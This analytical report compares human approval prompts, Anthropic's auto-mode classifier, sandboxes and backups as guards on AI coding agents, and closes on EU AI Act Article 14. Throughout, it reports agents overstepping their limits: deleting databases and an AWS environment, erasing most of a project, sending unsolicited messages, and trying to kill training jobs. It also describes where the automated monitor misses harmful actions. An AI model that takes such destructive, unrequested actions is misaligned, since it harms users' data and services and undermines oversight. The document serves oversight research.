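The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is usually called approval fatigue, and it resembles the automation complacency of Uber's test driver. Some of the drop may have another cause. People who click quickly see more prompts, so they may make up more of the testers who reached the later ones, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

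### What a second reviewer adds

Anthropic published enough figures to calculate the result of having both people and software check every command. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for interrupting someone dozens of times a session.

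If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 16. They refused fewer than half that many, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. Even 16 refusals would have raised the combined rate only to 90.5%.

If auto mode had only flagged commands and left the final decision to the testers, and they had approved the same commands as before, only the 137 commands in the top left cell, or 13%, would have been stopped. That figure is pessimistic, because a person would presumably read one flagged prompt a day more carefully than the fiftieth routine prompt of an afternoon.

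Auto mode is closer to the first arrangement. It blocks the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so the user is most likely to be deciding what to allow when the agent has repeatedly tried something risky.

### How people use prompts in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Careful users would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

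Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. This rate isn't directly comparable to the rate for permission prompts, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or expensive, while a permission prompt covers a single command. Still, users may engage with plans partly because plans describe in ordinary language what is about to change.

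A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either worked this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users would probably have no check.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, notes that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This can be a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, because a single request deleted it.

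### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results while making auto mode the default for most of its plans. It also advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

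The task was also artificial. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% could therefore be too high or too low, though only a very large error would reverse the comparison with 89%.

The experiment measured people clicking through a long series of prompts, which is how most users encounter them. A larger gap in the evidence is that it didn't test careful review, such as an engineer checking a single change to a live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and the experiment doesn't contradict that advice.

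Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. A model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had asked for it.

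These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones:

1,000 × 6.3% = 63 harmful sessions with manual approval

3,000 × 2.4% = 72 harmful sessions in auto mode

Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but slightly more harm. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also choose their mode, and people who work on fragile systems may prefer to approve commands by hand. The field comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

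### What the automated check misses

Auto mode did less well on real mistakes than on the experiment's commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 "overeager" actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, in which the agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode's check missed about nine of them (17%). With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

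Anthropic accepted some of those misses to keep the tool usable. The check starts with a fast filter that screens each action and errs towards blocking. A slower review then rechecks whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The filter alone would wrongly block about 850 safe actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. Both stages together would wrongly block about 40 and miss one or two. A user interrupted 850 times without need would probably switch the check off, so the second stage may make people safer overall even though it lets more dangerous actions through.

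In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Users who remember what they meant have an advantage over the check here, provided they read the approval prompt.

The check also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence the check's decision. But this means the check sometimes can't determine where the agent got the name of the thing it is about to delete. Grigorev's agent failed in a similar way, because the command was valid and the mistake was in a file the agent had unpacked earlier.

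The check does not cover changes the agent makes to files inside the project with its editing tools, because the user can normally review and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. This is reasonable for code the user has saved in version control, but it cannot restore edits the user has not saved there, like those OpenAI planted in its data destruction test.

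Anthropic also describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and to queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Three examples chosen by the developer are weak evidence of how often the check succeeds, but they show that it sometimes prevents a large loss.

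### Evidence from outside the company

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study with no company sponsor, tested human approval. Each of 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

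| How the group made decisions | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model reviewed first and passed some on | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules beforehand | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment. They saw only 18 prompts, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they often had something to catch. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want.

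In the second group, a model flagged actions and participants decided whether to approve them. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required.

Rules set in advance were meant to settle such questions before anyone was tired or busy. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they then saw. It is unclear from Yan's data why this group was more permissive than the others. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended. The difference from the model-reviewed group was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so that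 feeling was a poor guide to how much they stopped.

People may approve many actions out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than greater trust in the agent. Any tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as a considered preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make clear what the command would do. The reports include some attacks and untested weaknesses, and like other incident collections, they can't show how often approval fails. They do suggest that attention alone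 is not enough, because even a careful reader can't judge a command if the prompt doesn't show its effects.

There is little independent evidence on auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares it with other approval systems, but uses an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison cannot confirm Anthropic's 89%. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far. This result is consistent with the weakness Anthropic found in its own check.

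### The missing second approval at Amazon

An approval rule can also fail because the system never enforces it, as when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted an AWS environment in December 2025 and disrupted a service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the original account, which four people gave to the Financial Times.

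The newspaper reported that AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions, and that this engineer could make the change without the usual second sign-off. Wang and colleagues classify the case as one where old permissions carried over to new tasks. The people who lost the service had never interacted with the agent.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one region, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event brief but gave no duration of its own. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

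The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone implies, because both blame excessive access. Misconfigured access explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as a way to make the requested changes, so "not AI" is too strong. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards, which suggests that at least some people could previously avoid it and supports that part of the newspaper's account.

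It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. If Kiro's default prompt was on, one engineer presumably approved it. But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests nobody did. Amazon does not appear to have published its internal review. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon denies that this outage affected AWS.

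A second approver helps only if that person reads the change. If two people each refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and made their mistakes independently, they would together stop about 25%. Amazon's reviewers should do better than that, since a colleague examining one production change is less fatigued than someone answering their fiftieth prompt. But a company that sends its reviewers dozens of agent-written changes a day could easily cause the same fatigue.

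### What each guard depends on

Guards fail for different reasons, so an operator can choose among them partly by asking which conditions it can maintain.

| Guard | What it needs to work | A case where that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Attention, and a prompt that shows the effect | Grigorev let the agent run the deletion |
| Automated check | A correct reading of what the user has authorised | About nine of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions |
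| Narrow access | Foresight about what the task will require | Crane's token for changing web addresses |
| Sandbox | Upkeep as the work changes | The Codex user who turned it off and lost 240 GB |
| Backup or undo | Separation from the original | PocketOS's backups, stored with the database |

Narrow access is very dependable once it is in place, but the limit is hard to set because an operator has to predict which files and accounts a task will need when the agent itself works out the steps. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid access rules had contributed to 130 of their 290 reports. In some, the rules were too loose, and in others, strict rules had led users to remove them. Yan's participants avoided the problem by choosing "ask".

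Sandboxes have a similar weakness. Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked ordinary work such as running tests or building a program. The software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and users who often see that offer tend to turn the sandbox off. Similarly, a Cursor user disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The user apparently never restored the protection, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

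Even a working sandbox protects only what is outside it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked.

Backups can restore data whatever caused the deletion, including causes nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deletions that its users would regret, and a separate backup can restore 19 of every 20. The table applies the two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment to these deletions.

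| Guard before the deletion | Deletions that go ahead | Permanent losses without a backup | Permanent losses with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired human approval (13.6%) | 864 | 864 | 43 |
| Automated check (89%) | 110 | 110 | 5 or 6 |

The backup with inattentive approval leaves fewer permanent losses than the automated check alone. The 19 in 20 figure is hypothetical, and many users fall far short of it. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victims recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

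Backups most often fail because they aren't kept separate from the data they protect. Version control is an unreliable backup because it leaves out files the user has told it to ignore and usually keeps its history inside the project folder, where an agent's mistake can damage it. A delay before erasure, such as Railway's soft delete, doesn't require a separate copy, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time.

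Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system meant to make undo automatic. It sets aside every change an agent makes until the user accepts it, and it shows the agent what each command altered. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, YoloFS held the changes for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These are the designers' own tests, and the final review still requires the user's attention, though only once per task. The system also protects only local files, not remote databases.

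### Effects that no undo reaches

Some harm cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. No backup could recall the 500 unsolicited messages that OpenClaw sent from Chris Boyd's account, and a company can cancel a leaked password but not a leaked medical record. No technical remedy can reverse injury, death or time in jail. Lost time is also unrecoverable, including the Saturday PocketOS lost and the 13 hours Amazon lost, even if all the data is restored.

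Effects that can't be undone have to be prevented beforehand, so human attention is most useful there. An operator might let an agent edit files freely when a separate copy exists, and require approval only before it sends, publishes, pays or permanently erases something. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should state whether an action can be undone. With fewer prompts and clearer wording, people might well refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did, though none of these studies has tested that combination.

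The approach depends on the software correctly identifying irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi found actions hard to label this way, as did Yan, who had a model sort agent tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending, using only the tools' descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. If it is unclear whether a tool's actions can be reversed, the software should therefore treat them as irreversible, although this adds some prompts.

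Human approval cannot prevent harm that happens faster than a person can decide, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Only a more cautious design can help in such cases.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. This last requirement is meant to prevent cases like Yue's, in which messages telling the system to stop did not work.

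Article 14 also calls for supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The approval experiments support this objection, because testers refused less often as prompts accumulated, and the developer decides how many prompts there are. Reminding supervisors to stay alert is unlikely to help much if the product keeps wearing them out. A regulator could still interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that supervisors catch real errors, a far stronger requirement than awareness of the bias.

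An extra rule covers remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even without a waiver, the rule may share the weakness of Detroit's first reform, because two people can both mistake the same lookalike for the person sought.

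Article 14 would not cover most of the agents in the earlier cases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk list covers uses in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A coding agent that works on a car rental database does not obviously fit that list. Self-driving cars come under separate EU vehicle law.

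Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted amendments that postponed it without changing its wording.

| System | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as policing and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
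| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A European police force that already uses a high-risk face recognition system could have until August 2030 to meet the oversight rules, unless the system's design changes significantly before then.
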